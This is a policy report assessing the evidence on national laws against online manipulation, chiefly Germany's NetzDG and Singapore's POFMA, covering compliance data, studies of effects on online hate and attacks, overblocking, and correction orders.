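# What National Laws Against Online Manipulation Achieved, and What They Imply for Unilateral AI Rules

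## What the laws set out to do and how their results are measured

Since 2017, Germany, Canada, Singapore, South Korea, the European Union, several American states and others have passed laws against online manipulation. Different laws target illegal posts, false statements, political ads with hidden sponsors, and faked recordings of candidates. In nearly every case, one jurisdiction legislated for its own territory, while the large platforms were headquartered elsewhere and many of the people posting were abroad. A government now considering rules for AI-generated propaganda is in much the same position, so the results of these laws are the best available guide to what it could achieve alone.

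Much of this lawmaking goes back to the 2016 American presidential election. Staff of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian company in St Petersburg with close ties to the Kremlin, posed as Americans on social media and posted about race, immigration and gun rights. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, published in October 2019, put their output at over 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets. The company bought fewer than 3,400 ads, for about $100,000 over two years, though early press coverage concentrated on them. Its operations cost about $1.25 million a month. The committee concluded that the Russian government had directed the campaign to hurt Hillary Clinton and help Donald Trump. The IRA posted more after election day than before.

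A campaign of this kind is called an influence operation, meaning an organised attempt, often by a foreign state or a hidden sponsor, to shift public opinion by deceptive means. The only deception can be about who is speaking. Many IRA posts expressed opinions that a real American could lawfully have posted, but they appeared under invented names. The Carnegie Endowment's *Countering Disinformation Effectively* (2024) notes that some researchers prefer "influence operation" to "disinformation", partly because "disinformation" emphasises falsity.

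Legislators elsewhere took the American experience as a warning. Germany's governing parties cited it in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Rechtsdurchsetzung in sozialen Netzwerken* (2017), the bill that became the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), although their main concern was hate crime, followed by "fake news". Canada's Elections Modernization Act (2018) required large platforms to publish a register of political ads. The Parliament of Singapore's *Report of the Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods* describes cases from around the world in which foreign states used falsehoods to turn people in a target country against each other, and domestic groups did the same at elections.

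Deepfakes became a policy concern later. A deepfake is realistic video, sound or images of people or events, made or altered with AI. By South Korea's 2025 presidential election, a person could make a convincing campaign-style fake in under two minutes with publicly available tools, according to Asia News Network's *Deepfakes cast shadow over South Korea's presidential election*.

All of these rules are unilateral, meaning that one jurisdiction adopts them without waiting for others to do the same. EU law counts as unilateral here, although it covers 27 countries, because the EU did not wait for the United States or any other outside country.

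### Five legal instruments

Governments have used five main instruments, and the choice decides who has to act.

| Instrument | Example | Date | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to delete | Germany's NetzDG | In force October 2017, main duties from January 2018 | For-profit social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany |
| Government correction order | Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) | In force October 2019 | People who post false statements of fact, and platforms that carry them |
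| Ban on AI-made election content | Article 82-8 of South Korea's Public Official Election Act | Passed December 2023, in force January 2024 | Everyone, for 90 days before an election |
| Ad disclosure | EU regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising (TTPA) | Fully applicable since 10 October 2025 | Sponsors of political ads, the firms that place them and the publishers that run them |
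| Blocking of a service | Ukraine's presidential decree against Russian social networks | May 2017 | Internet access providers in Ukraine |

According to ITIF's *Germany's Content Moderation Regulation* (2025), the German rule gave platforms 24 hours after a complaint to remove "clearly illegal" content and seven days to remove other illegal content, with fines of up to €50 million for systematic failure. Content was illegal if it breached listed sections of the German criminal code, such as those on incitement to hatred, insult or defamation, so the rule did not cover a lawful opinion posted by a foreign agent pretending to be German.

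Singapore's ministers can issue an order when a false statement of fact has reached people in Singapore through the internet and acting is in the public interest. They usually issue a correction notice, and the POFMA Office's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act* stresses that the original post may stay up beside it. According to Singapore Statutes Online's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (2019), a statement counts as false even if it is misleading only in part or only in its context. Unlike NetzDG, the act also covers "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", which is joint activity through two or more accounts to mislead users in Singapore.

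Open Net Korea, a digital rights group, points out that South Korea's ban covers realistic AI-made campaign material whether the content is true or false, and whether or not the person shown agreed. Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'* gives the maximum penalties as seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won.

Disclosure laws require sponsors to identify themselves but don't restrict what their ads say. They usually require a label on the ad and an ad library, which is a public, searchable record of the ads a platform has shown, with some data on sponsor, spending and audience. Blocking is the bluntest of the five approaches. Ukraine's government ordered internet providers to block entire social networks, including VKontakte, regardless of what their users had posted.

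How a law is enforced depends heavily on whom it binds. The German bill's drafters expected it to cover at most ten companies, all with legal departments and business that penalties could hurt. The Korean ban applies to anyone, so the authorities must first find the author, who may be in another country.

### From the law to its purpose

No legislator wants deletions or ad labels for their own sake. Between the text of a law and its purpose lie four steps:

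1. The people and companies bound by the law do what it requires.
2. The content online changes.
3. Fewer people see the harmful material.
4. Beliefs, votes or conduct shift less than they otherwise would have.

Complying with a law does not guarantee that the law achieves its aim. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess and reduce risks to elections every year. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that this governs the platform's process and leaves the content to the company. It gives the example of Romania, whose constitutional court annulled a presidential vote in December 2024 after reports of a covert campaign on TikTok. A platform that had studied that risk diligently but handled it badly would still have complied.

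Removing a lot of content can also do little to reduce exposure. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users during the 2016 campaign and linked their answers to the posts in their feeds. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of all exposures to the Russian accounts, and 1 percent of the Russian accounts produced 89 percent of the Russian material in those feeds. A platform could therefore have reported deleting the other 99 percent of the accounts while cutting exposure by only about a tenth.

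The link from exposure to belief is the least certain. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to posts from Russian accounts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. In the last month of the campaign, their respondents saw an average of about 4 such posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, most of whom hardly needed persuading to vote for Trump, saw roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did.

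That is strong evidence about Twitter in 2016 but weaker evidence about anything else. The study did not cover Facebook, which more Americans used, or the emails that Russian military intelligence stole and leaked. By contrast, *Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact* (2020) found significant differences in how Twitter users behaved before and after contact with IRA accounts. But people also behave differently in the last weeks of an election campaign, and a before-and-after comparison alone cannot separate that effect from the effect of contact.

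Most evidence on the laws themselves covers only compliance or content. Companies publish what they did, and researchers can collect posts, but the platforms hold the data on who saw them, and the effect on those people is harder still to establish. The wider research on countermeasures does not provide this evidence either. *Review of social science research on the impact of countermeasures* (Courchesne, Ilhardt and Shapiro, 2021) examined 223 studies. Some 42 percent mainly measured beliefs, but mostly in laboratories and online surveys, where participants read a fact-check and then answered questions. Only 6 percent measured real-world behaviour and 2 percent online behaviour. None tested a measure aimed at the people who run manipulation operations, whom deletion duties and criminal bans are supposed to affect.

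Few studies follow a law's effects from online content to offline harm. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) does so for NetzDG, measuring both hateful posts and offline hate crimes.

### What counts as a result

Besides its intended effect, a law can have several others, and each needs its own kind of data.

Compliance is whether the platforms, advertisers or developers bound by a law do what it requires. Company reports are the obvious source, but companies have an interest in looking compliant, so outsiders need a way to check them. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) proposes one for Instagram. The DSA requires the company to publish summary reports and to file a record of its individual moderation decisions, so an outsider can compare the two. A mismatch is a warning sign, but a match shows only that the two are consistent,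 not that the decisions were right.

Overblocking is the removal of lawful content because of a law aimed at unlawful content. Measuring it requires someone qualified to judge a sample of the deleted posts against the law, which is seldom possible because the posts are gone. NetzDG required platforms to keep deleted posts for ten weeks as evidence. But when the German government reviewed the law in September 2020, it conceded that it lacked the data to judge the quality of the platforms' decisions, according to the University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter*.

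Circumvention means continuing the regulated activity in a form or place that the rule does not cover. The text of the statute often shows where the gaps are. The *Network Enforcement Act* (2017) exempted networks with fewer than two million registered users in Germany and services designed for individual communication. If a group moved from Facebook to a private messenger, Facebook's figures would improve even though the group was still active. Detecting the move would require data from both services.

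Sometimes a company withdraws a service from a jurisdiction instead of meeting the rules for it. Withdrawal is easy to observe because companies announce it and their ad libraries stop growing. It also distorts compliance statistics, because a firm that stops selling political ads has no unlabelled ones to count.

A cross-border effect is any change that a law causes outside the jurisdiction that passed it. A platform may apply one country's standard everywhere, another parliament may copy the text, or a targeted state may retaliate. The Carnegie Endowment finds that bans on foreign platforms and state media cut access to the banned outlets, and that the targeted state may retaliate against democratic media. Measuring cross-border effects requires evidence from abroad on what the platform does in countries without the law, what later bills borrowed, and when the retaliation came.

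### Comparing with a country that did not legislate

Hateful posts may decline after a law because of the law or because news coverage shifted to other topics. Researchers usually separate these explanations with a difference-in-differences estimate, which compares the change in a group affected by the law with the change in an unaffected group.

In a hypothetical example, countries A and B are neighbours that share a language, but only A passes a deletion law. Researchers count hateful posts per 1,000 posts in both countries a year before the law and a year after it.

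| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (law) | 20 | 14 | −6 |
| Country B (no law) | 16 | 13 | −3 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is (−6) − (−3) = −3. Country A's figure fell by 6, but country B's fell by 3, so a fall of 3 would probably have happened in A anyway, and the remaining 3 are the effect of the law. Looking only at country A would overstate the effect as a fall of 6, while the law would look like a failure if only the "after" figures were compared, because A is still worse than B.

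The comparison is valid only if, without the law, both countries would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can make this plausible by showing that the two changed in parallel in earlier years, but they cannot prove it. An election or a terrorist attack in only one of the countries would distort the comparison.

A cross-border effect would also distort the result, by making the law look weaker than it was. If the platform finds it simpler to apply A's standard to every post in the shared language, and this causes 2 of the 3 points by which hate fell in B, then only 1 point of that fall would have happened without the law. The true effect in A is then 5 points, but the calculation still gives 3.

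*Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) used this design to study NetzDG, comparing German tweets about migration with Austrian ones. Jiménez Durán and colleagues instead compared places within Germany that had more and less exposure to far-right social media. Neither design can show by itself why hateful posts declined. The platform may have deleted only illegal posts, or lawful but rude ones as well, or users may have become more careful or left.

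### Why removal counts do not show success

The figure governments and companies quote most often is the number of items removed, which is available because the laws require it. The German bill, for instance, required platforms to report how many complaints they had received, how many had led to deletion, and how quickly.

A removal count is roughly the number of harmful items multiplied by the share that somebody finds and removes, so a change in the count could come from either. Suppose a country has 1,000 election deepfakes in one year and moderators catch 10 percent, which makes 100 removals. If there are 500 deepfakes the next time and better software catches 40 percent, the count doubles to 200 even though the number of deepfakes has halved. The count can also fall without any drop in deepfakes if operators learn to hide them better.

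South Korea's National Election Commission identified 129 unlawful election deepfakes between 29 January and 16 February 2024, according to The Korea Times (2024). The figure alone is not enough to tell whether that was nearly all of them or a small fraction. The Senate investigators had the same difficulty with the 2016 US election. They relied largely on the platforms to identify Russian accounts, and although the companies had taken down every IRA account in the committee's data by the autumn of 2017, outside researchers kept finding more. The Carnegie Endowment considers it possible that continuous takedowns reduce the influence of fake networks, but the evidence is fragmentary, and much of it comes from unverified company statements.

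A removal rate is a better measure than the total number of removals, provided that someone other than the platform decides which posts the rate is based on. In early 2017 the German youth-protection body jugendschutz.net monitored how platforms handled complaints about illegal posts. YouTube deleted the illegal content in 90 percent of cases, Facebook in 39 percent and Twitter in 1 percent, and the drafters of NetzDG used these figures to argue that voluntary promises had failed. Even such a rate covers only posts that someone noticed and reported. To estimate how much illegal content goes unreported, researchers need people who can judge posts against the law and a random sample of everything on the platform, which they generally depend on the company to provide.

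## Germany's duty to delete illegal posts: compliance, effect and lawful posts removed

Germany tried a voluntary agreement before it passed NetzDG. More than 1.3 million refugees entered the country in 2015 and 2016, and attacks on them rose steeply. The Amadeu Antonio Foundation, a German charity, and the refugee organisation Pro Asyl counted 10,080 attacks from 2016 through 2019. In December 2015 Facebook, Google and Twitter promised to remove hate speech promptly. According to Jiménez Durán and colleagues, the justice minister, Heiko Maas, decided after some months that the companies were not taking user complaints seriously, and he presented a draft law in March 2017.

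Because of this history, the act provides limited evidence about influence operations. It covered false statements only if they broke the criminal code, for example by defaming somebody. The studies of the act's effect measure hate, and most of the people they follow were probably genuine users with strong opinions, so any conclusions about covert campaigns are inferences.

### From complaint to deletion

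The act's deadlines of 24 hours and seven days began only when somebody complained, and platforms did not have to look for illegal posts themselves. On Twitter, users with a German internet address who reported a tweet saw an extra menu option, "Covered by Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz", which users in Austria did not get. Anyone who picked it had to choose which section of the criminal code the tweet had violated and confirm that they knew a false report broke Twitter's rules. In the first version of their paper, from December 2021, Andres and Slivko suspected that this would deter many people, and added that readers who share the poster's views are unlikely to report a hateful post.

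That second weakness probably matters more for influence operations than for hate speech. Readers who agree with a fake account posing as a fellow citizen, and believe it is real, have no reason to complain, unlike someone who reads an insult to their own religion.

After a complaint, the company could remove the post, warn the account that had published it, or block that account temporarily or permanently. Companies could be fined for systematic failures, such as having no working complaint procedure or reporting on it incorrectly. Parliament did not penalize single wrong decisions, so that companies would not delete every doubtful-looking post. Platforms also had to name a contact person in Germany and publish a report on their handling of complaints every six months.

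Companies usually checked a reported post against their own rules first and, if it broke them, deleted it worldwide. If the post passed, they checked it against the German criminal code and, if it was illegal, blocked it only in Germany. Compliance with German law therefore depended largely on rules that American companies had written for the whole world.

### What the platforms reported

The first reports covered January to June 2018. Facebook received complaints about 1,704 items through its NetzDG form and removed 21.2 percent of them. YouTube received about 215,000 and removed 27.1 percent, and Twitter received about 265,000 and removed 10.8 percent.

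Facebook had 95 percent of the daily users of social networks in Germany that year, yet it counted fewer than one complaint for every 150 at Twitter. This was because Facebook kept its NetzDG complaint form separate from the ordinary reporting button. It handled complaints made with the button under its house rules and left them out of the NetzDG count. Echikson and Knodt, whose 2018 analysis Andres and Slivko cite, thought Facebook had a motive for this, because a company that deletes a post under its own rules avoids the legal consequences of handling it under the act.

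It is also hard to judge compliance from the removal rates. A low rate could mean that Twitter ignored valid complaints or that users complained about lawful tweets. Kasakowskij and colleagues (2020) examined Twitter's reports and concluded that most of the tweets users had complained about were apparently lawful. The reports also cannot show whether the companies did better than in the monitoring of early 2017, because no outsider had judged the posts first.

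For all of 2018, Twitter reported close to 500,000 complaints and at least 50,000 removals. Both numbers stayed roughly level until 2019, and removals grew strongly in the second half of that year.

Liesching and colleagues, a group of German legal scholars, surveyed the platforms for a 2021 study of the act. The platforms gave the act little credit for the rise in deletions and attributed it to their own house rules. Twitter said the act had not increased deletions at all, since its rules already covered most of what the act listed. Companies have an interest in saying so, because it makes regulation look unnecessary.

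### The fines

The Federal Office of Justice, an agency under the justice ministry, enforced the act. By 31 May 2020 it had opened about 1,440 proceedings, some 1,330 of them after outside reports and 110 on its own initiative. It had closed 583 and imposed one fine, which was not yet final, according to figures published by the Bundestag.

The office imposed that fine on Facebook on 3 July 2019, demanding €2 million over the company's first transparency report, as Drabiniok describes in *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook* (2019). The office objected that the report covered only a fraction of the complaints about illegal posts because it left out complaints made through Facebook's ordinary flagging process. By September 2021 Facebook had paid €5 million in all, and no other company's fine had become final.

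Telegram, a messenger service that also offers public channels, was harder to reach. The office accused it of having no way to report illegal content and no legal representative in Germany. Without a representative, the office had nobody to deliver letters to, which made it difficult to punish the lack of a reporting channel. It tried diplomatic mail to the company's supposed headquarters in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2022 it finally announced two fines totalling €5.125 million in the official gazette, and a law firm then came forward on Telegram's behalf. The office upheld the fines in April 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation.

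A court in Bonn later overturned both. According to heise online's *Wrong recipient*, the office had addressed them to Telegram FZ-LLC, the company named in the app stores, but another company, Telegram Messenger Inc., very probably ran the service. The judge thought the office should have checked the privacy policy. The court did not need to decide whether the act applied to Telegram, which the company disputed. The prosecutors could still appeal, but by then the DSA had displaced most of NetzDG.

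The German state is therefore known to have received only Facebook's €5 million, a tenth of the maximum fine for a single offence. In these cases the office punished faulty reporting and missing procedures, not failures to delete illegal posts, which are harder to prove. If the act changed what people could read, it did so mostly through the threat of fines. Both main studies of the act's effect used tweets, and Twitter had paid no fine by the time their data end.

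### Tweets about refugees and religion

Twitter applied the same content rules in Germany and Austria, so Andres and Slivko can separate the effect of the act from the effect of Twitter's own rules by comparing the two countries. They have revised their paper since 2021, and the figures here come from the March 2023 version.

Andres and Slivko compared 602 people in Germany who followed accounts of the far-right Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) with 735 followers of its Austrian counterpart, the FPÖ, who lived outside Germany, most of them in Austria. The two groups had written 160,474 tweets about migration or religion between July 2016 and June 2019, a period covering the eighteen months before and after the law's main duties began. Andres and Slivko scored each tweet with Perspective, a Google program that estimates how likely readers are to find a text abusive. It gives scores from 0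 to 100 on several scales, including toxicity, insult and "identity attack", which means hostility to someone because of a trait such as religion or origin.

The averages before any statistical adjustment look like this:

| Scale | Germany, before | Germany, after | Comparison group, before | Comparison group, after | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 45.4 | 42.0 | 40.3 | 42.8 | −5.9 |
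| Severe toxicity | 33.4 | 28.7 | 28.4 | 28.3 | −4.6 |
| Identity attack | 59.9 | 57.4 | 52.8 | 58.6 | −8.3 |

For severe toxicity, almost the whole difference comes from the fall in Germany. For identity attacks, 5.8 of the 8.3 points come from a rise in the comparison group. That estimate therefore assumes that identity attacks by German users would have risen as much without the act. This is a strong assumption because the two countries' politics diverged at that time. Both countries elected parliaments in the autumn of 2017, but the FPÖ then joined the Austrian government while the AfD went into opposition in Germany.

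Andres and Slivko's regression removes some of the problem by comparing each user's tweets with the same user's earlier ones and adjusting for elections, terrorist attacks and the general trend. The estimates shrink to −2.2 points for toxicity, −1.9 for severe toxicity and −2.6 for identity attacks. The two groups had moved in parallel before the act. Andres and Slivko found no effect when they pretended that the act had started a year early, and their results held when they left out the second half of 2017, with its election campaigns.

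They summarise this as a fall of 6 to 11 percent in average hate intensity. Both figures measure severe toxicity, but against different averages. A drop of 1.9 points is 6 percent of the average score of 30 in tweets about migration and religion. Almost the same drop is 11 percent of the average of 18 across all 2.3 million tweets by these users. The 6 percent figure is fairer because the effect appeared only in tweets about migration and religion.

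The number of hateful tweets, meaning those that scored above 80 for identity attack, also fell by 11 percent, or about one per user every three months. The December 2021 version of the paper estimated a similar fall of 10 percent. The numbers of insulting, profane and threatening tweets did not change significantly, though Perspective recognises threats poorly.

The cause of the fall is less certain, because Andres and Slivko could collect only tweets that were still online in May 2020, and their data cannot distinguish deleted tweets from tweets that were never written. They argue that users censored themselves, because the scores dropped during 2018, whereas Twitter's removals under the act did not grow until 2019. Each user's typical tweet also became clearly milder, while there was a weaker change in the harshest tweets, which a platform would delete first.

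Jiménez Durán's 2022 field experiment also makes deletion an unlikely cause. Twitter deleted 3.5 percent of the hateful tweets that the experimenter reported and 2.1 percent of those that nobody had reported. But the experiment found no sign that people whose tweets were deleted became more careful afterwards, which counts against the theory of self-censorship. Perhaps news of the law restrained people more than losing a tweet did, but none of this evidence can confirm that.

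For influence operations, the reason for the German result matters more than its size. People censor themselves only if they have something to lose, such as a long-standing account or a name that the police could trace. A paid operator with replaceable accounts has much less to fear from a deletion. If self-censorship produced most of the German result, a similar law would probably affect organised campaigns less than citizens.

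Andres and Slivko also checked whether users were evading the act. Telegram was outside the act until spring 2021, and extremists were already using it. But only 20 percent of the German users in the sample stopped tweeting about these topics after the act, compared with 24 percent in the comparison group, which is decent evidence against a mass departure. Some users may still have kept tweeting while saving their worst remarks for Telegram. The share of tweets with images, videos or links did not change, but Andres and Slivko could not check what the images contained.

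Some users moved in the other direction. Around 2019, people who wanted to escape hate reportedly switched their Twitter profiles to Germany.

### A second estimate, from inside Germany

Jiménez Durán and colleagues compared Twitter users within Germany who had a record of abusive tweets with those who didn't, before and after the act became law in October 2017. The act should have affected the first group more. They collected all 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the German word for refugee, and used Perspective to score them from 0 to 1. The numbers here come from the newest full version of their paper, from February 2024.

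The study defined the exposed group in two ways. Users whose earlier tweets were in the most toxic quarter became 19 percent less toxic relative to other users. Followers of the AfD became 5 percent less toxic.

The larger figure probably overstates the effect. Jiménez Durán and colleagues selected these users because their tweets before the act were unusually toxic. Some people land in such a group by chance, for example because they wrote only three tweets about refugees, all in a bad week. Their later tweets would return to normal even without the act. This return would begin exactly when the act did, because the selection used tweets up to that date, so the steady trend beforehand does not rule it out. The 5 percent estimate for AfD followers is more reliable because they were selected by the accounts they followed. It is also close to the result of the Austrian comparison.

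The choice of group also changed between versions of the study. In October 2023, Jiménez Durán and colleagues reported the 19 percent figure for the most toxic tenth of users, and gave the fall among far-right users as 4 percent in their summary and around 5 percent in the text. Anyone quoting the study should therefore specify the group and the version.

In their example, the 19 percent is roughly the difference between "refugee scum must be removed from Germany", which scores 0.92, and "these refugees should get out of Germany", which scores 0.84. Both sentences make the same demand, and the second leaves out the abuse. That may be exactly what a law against incitement and insult is for, but a propagandist who wants Germans to turn against refugees loses little by using the second sentence. Language models can do the rewriting. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline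 Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, suggest using them to soften hateful posts instead of deleting them, and nothing stops an operator from doing the same before posting.

The effect among AfD followers did not last. Their tweets became milder until the end of 2018, then much harsher in early 2019, when a refugee stood trial for the rape and murder of a 14-year-old girl and AfD politicians used the case to stir up fear. Such a large swing after one news event suggests how small 5 percent is.

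### Attacks on refugees

To estimate the act's effect offline, Jiménez Durán and colleagues sorted the 10,080 recorded attacks, most of them damage to refugee housing, by municipality and quarter. They measured exposure to online hate in each place by the AfD's Facebook followers per head, using the home towns of 34,389 people who had interacted with the party's page. If online hate leads to attacks and the act reduced online hate, attacks should have fallen more where the party had more followers per head.

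The reduction was small. After the act, a municipality with one standard deviation more AfD followers per head had about 1 percent fewer attacks per quarter, relative to other places. The October 2023 version reports almost the same coefficient, but as 0.9 percentage points. Both figures are differences between municipalities, so they don't show the act's effect on the national total.

Attacks fell across Germany as the refugee crisis passed, but the method removes changes that happened everywhere at once. Before the act, attacks had also followed similar trends in places with more and fewer AfD followers. Coincidence is an unlikely explanation, because another cause would have to reduce attacks specifically where the AfD had many Facebook followers. Places where it merely had many voters saw, if anything, a relative increase.

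Jiménez Durán and colleagues conclude from two further tests that attacks fell because the act made it harder to find accomplices online. In a large household survey, social media users did not become friendlier to refugees between 2016 and 2018 relative to non-users. The act's effect was also twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, but the number of attackers was known in only 9 percent of cases, so this second result is suggestive at best.

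The national estimate comes from a synthetic control, a weighted average of 21 other countries, with weights chosen so that its hate-crime rate matches Germany's before the law. The estimated effect is the gap between the two rates after the law. From 2018 to 2020, Germany had 0.03 fewer hate crimes per 10,000 inhabitants than the synthetic control, or about 250 fewer a year in a population of about 83 million. The estimate covers all violent hate crimes, including those unrelated to refugees.

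To check whether the gap could be due to chance, they repeated the analysis for each of the other countries as if it had passed the law. Germany stood out the most of the 22 countries, which gives a p-value of 0.045 (1 in 22), the lowest possible with that many countries. Homicides, which the act should not affect, showed no comparable gap.

The figure of 250 is still less reliable than the comparison between municipalities. Lithuania makes up 55 percent of the artificial Germany. Dropping it did not change the result, but it is a strange stand-in for a country with thirty times its population. A larger problem is that the method counts any change unique to Germany after 2017 as an effect of the act. German hate crime had risen when unusually many refugees arrived, and some of the later fall may reflect the end of that episode. The comparison with homicides cannot rule this out, because there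 was no reason to expect the refugee crisis to change the homicide rate.

The mechanism again limits how far these results apply to manipulation. If the act worked by keeping local attackers from finding each other, that would do little against an influence operation, whose staff already know one another. The study found no effect on attitudes, and that result is more relevant because influence operations aim to change attitudes.

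### Lawful comments that disappeared

Critics of the act expected companies to delete lawful posts to avoid fines. The main figures supporting them come from *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that campaigns for free expression.

Its researchers chose 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels of media and politicians, 20 each in Germany, France and Sweden. For two weeks in each country, in June and July 2023, they collected the comments under new posts every eight or ten minutes and noted which ones disappeared. They found that 43,497 of 1,276,731 comments disappeared. Lawyers from each country then judged random samples of the missing comments against national criminal law.

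The last column below multiplies the two figures before it, to give the number of lawful comments that vanished out of every 10,000 posted.

| | Comments deleted | Lawful share of the deleted | Lawful comments deleted per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.58% | 99.7% | 58 |
| France, Facebook | 1.19% | 92.1% | 110 |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.46% | 94.6% | 44 |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.46% | 98.9% | 1,133 |
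| France, YouTube | 7.23% | 87.5% | 633 |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.07% | 94.6% | 385 |

The Future of Free Speech suggests that the high German shares could reflect companies' fear of the fines, but the lawful share was also high in two countries without such a law. In Sweden, 94.6 percent of missing comments were lawful. In Denmark, an earlier study of five news pages on Facebook, published in 2020 with much the same method, found that 98.9 percent of removed comments were lawful, the same share as on German YouTube. The act could therefore account for at most the few points by which Germany exceeds its neighbours.

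The researchers also could not tell whether a comment had been deleted by the platform, the page's administrator or its author, who had perhaps noticed a typing error. NetzDG put pressure only on the platform. Meta reported that between April and September 2023 it had itself found between 88.8 and 94.8 percent of the content it acted on, mostly without waiting for the kind of complaints on which the act relied. There is no equivalent figure for comments on YouTube, where most of the German deletions took place.

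The choice of pages may explain part of the gap between countries. Four of the five politicians whose YouTube channels represent Germany belonged to the AfD, while the French and Swedish lists had a different mix. Channel owners attract different comments and delete them by different standards. Facebook is subject to the same German law and fines, but lawful comments there disappeared about half as often in Germany as in France.

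The lawful comments that were deleted included advertisements for love spells, fraudulent offers of money and comments that nobody could decipher. But on average, more than 56 percent of the deleted comments were plain expressions of opinion, such as a German comment calling the climate crisis a fantasy. A good deal of ordinary political speech disappeared from these pages, whoever removed it.

The percentage of deleted comments that were lawful also doesn't establish the report's conclusion that removing too much may be a bigger problem than removing too little. That comparison requires knowing how many illegal comments stayed up, and the lawyers judged only the deleted ones. The collection may also have missed comments that an automatic filter removed within the first few minutes. If filters are best at catching plainly illegal comments, the collected deletions will include a higher share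 of lawful comments than deletions overall.

The study's main limitation is that it covers only two weeks, five and a half years after the main duties began. Showing that the act increased the deletion of lawful comments would require the same measurement from 2017. The report's introduction mentions other publications that found a significant increase in deletions in Germany after the act, with results that vary by method. But the act was meant to increase deletions, and the number of lawful comments among those deleted is missing.

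German lawyers and officials did not settle the matter. The government's evaluation of September 2020 was favourable on the whole, although it lacked data on individual decisions. Liesching and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the act had only "marginal importance" in practice. This criticism also counts against widespread overblocking, since an act that hardly changes what companies delete cannot cause them to remove many lawful posts.

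*Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?* (Alkiviadou, 2025) argues that NetzDG and the DSA put freedom of expression at risk because they hand decisions about speech to private companies. This legal objection applies even if platforms removed few lawful posts. Alkiviadou is a fellow of The Future of Free Speech, but the argument does not depend on that organization's survey. Under NetzDG, a company faced no penalty for deleting a lawful post by mistake but up to €50 million for systematically neglecting complaints about illegal posts, so it had an incentive to delete too much.

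Counts of deleted posts don't capture self-censorship. If Andres and Slivko are right that users moderated their own language, some of what users held back was probably lawful, since Perspective measures how rude a post is, not whether it is illegal. Jiménez Durán and colleagues looked for signs that people had withdrawn from debate, but found that abusive users tweeted more about refugees after the act than before, relative to other users. The regulated platforms, Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube, also gained about 8 percent more users in Germany than one would expect from other countries and from unregulated sites such as Wikipedia. The researchers read this as a sign that most people prefer somewhat stricter moderation. However, their traffic data start only in January 2017, which leaves three quarters as a baseline.

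They are more cautious about the law than these results might suggest. Germany fell from third place in 2016 to seventeenth in 2020 in an index of freedom of expression based on expert opinion, and they cannot say whether the act contributed. In *Moderating Without Censuring*, Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán add that their separate research found that removing toxic posts can distort online debate as much as removing whole topics would. Abusive posts can express views that few polite posts do.

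Companies had to keep deleted posts for ten weeks. These posts were better evidence on overblocking, but Twitter did not give researchers access to the tweets it had taken down.

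## Government orders to correct or block false statements: Singapore and France

Under NetzDG, companies decided whether a post was illegal, and the state punished only faulty complaint procedures. Singapore and France let public officials rule on individual statements instead. In Singapore a minister decides and a court may review the decision later, while in France a judge decides, and only around elections. Singapore's authorities had issued about 200 orders by July 2026, but the French power has hardly been used.

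### How an order works in Singapore

Singapore Statutes Online lists six public-interest grounds on which a minister can use POFMA, including security, public health, elections and relations with other countries. The broadest is preventing a loss of public confidence in the government or a public agency, so ministers can act against false claims about their own departments. An order then goes through these steps:

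1. The minister instructs the POFMA Office, which sends the author a correction direction. The author must post a notice that the statement is false, usually with a link to the government's account.
2. If the author has not done so, typically within a day, the office can order the platform to show the notice to every user who has opened the post. For a separate website, the media regulator can order internet providers to block it.
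3. If a site or page has carried three such falsehoods within six months, the communications minister can make it a "declared online location". Its owner must then warn readers and may not earn money from it. If the owner ignores this, the government can order platforms to block the page.
4. The recipient of a direction can ask the minister to cancel it and, if the minister refuses, appeal to the High Court.

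During an election campaign, senior civil servants take over the ministers' role. They issued 20 correction directions in the 2020 campaign.

The order to platforms can reach people who have already read the post, whom a deletion would miss. The government wants a correction to reach at least as many readers as the falsehood did, according to an answer in Parliament reproduced in the Leader of the Opposition's *Inclusion of POFMA Correction Direction on Main Page of Asia Sentinel Website* (2023). It therefore required the news site Asia Sentinel to carry a notice on its main page as well as beside the article. Asia Sentinel's *Singapore Government Demand for Correction* (2023) published the notice but added that the site stood by its story, so readers saw two conflicting accounts.

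Speed was one of the arguments for giving the power to ministers. *Five years of Pofma* (Goh, 2024), an analysis of every order for The Straits Times, a Singapore newspaper, found that orders came an average of 6.25 days after the post, though the most common interval was one day. Within a day, the authorities refuted a rumour that Covid-19 had closed a railway station, but they took 40 days to act on a blog post about vaccines. A viral post can spread widely in a week, though an order to the platform can still get a correction to people who saw the post earlier.

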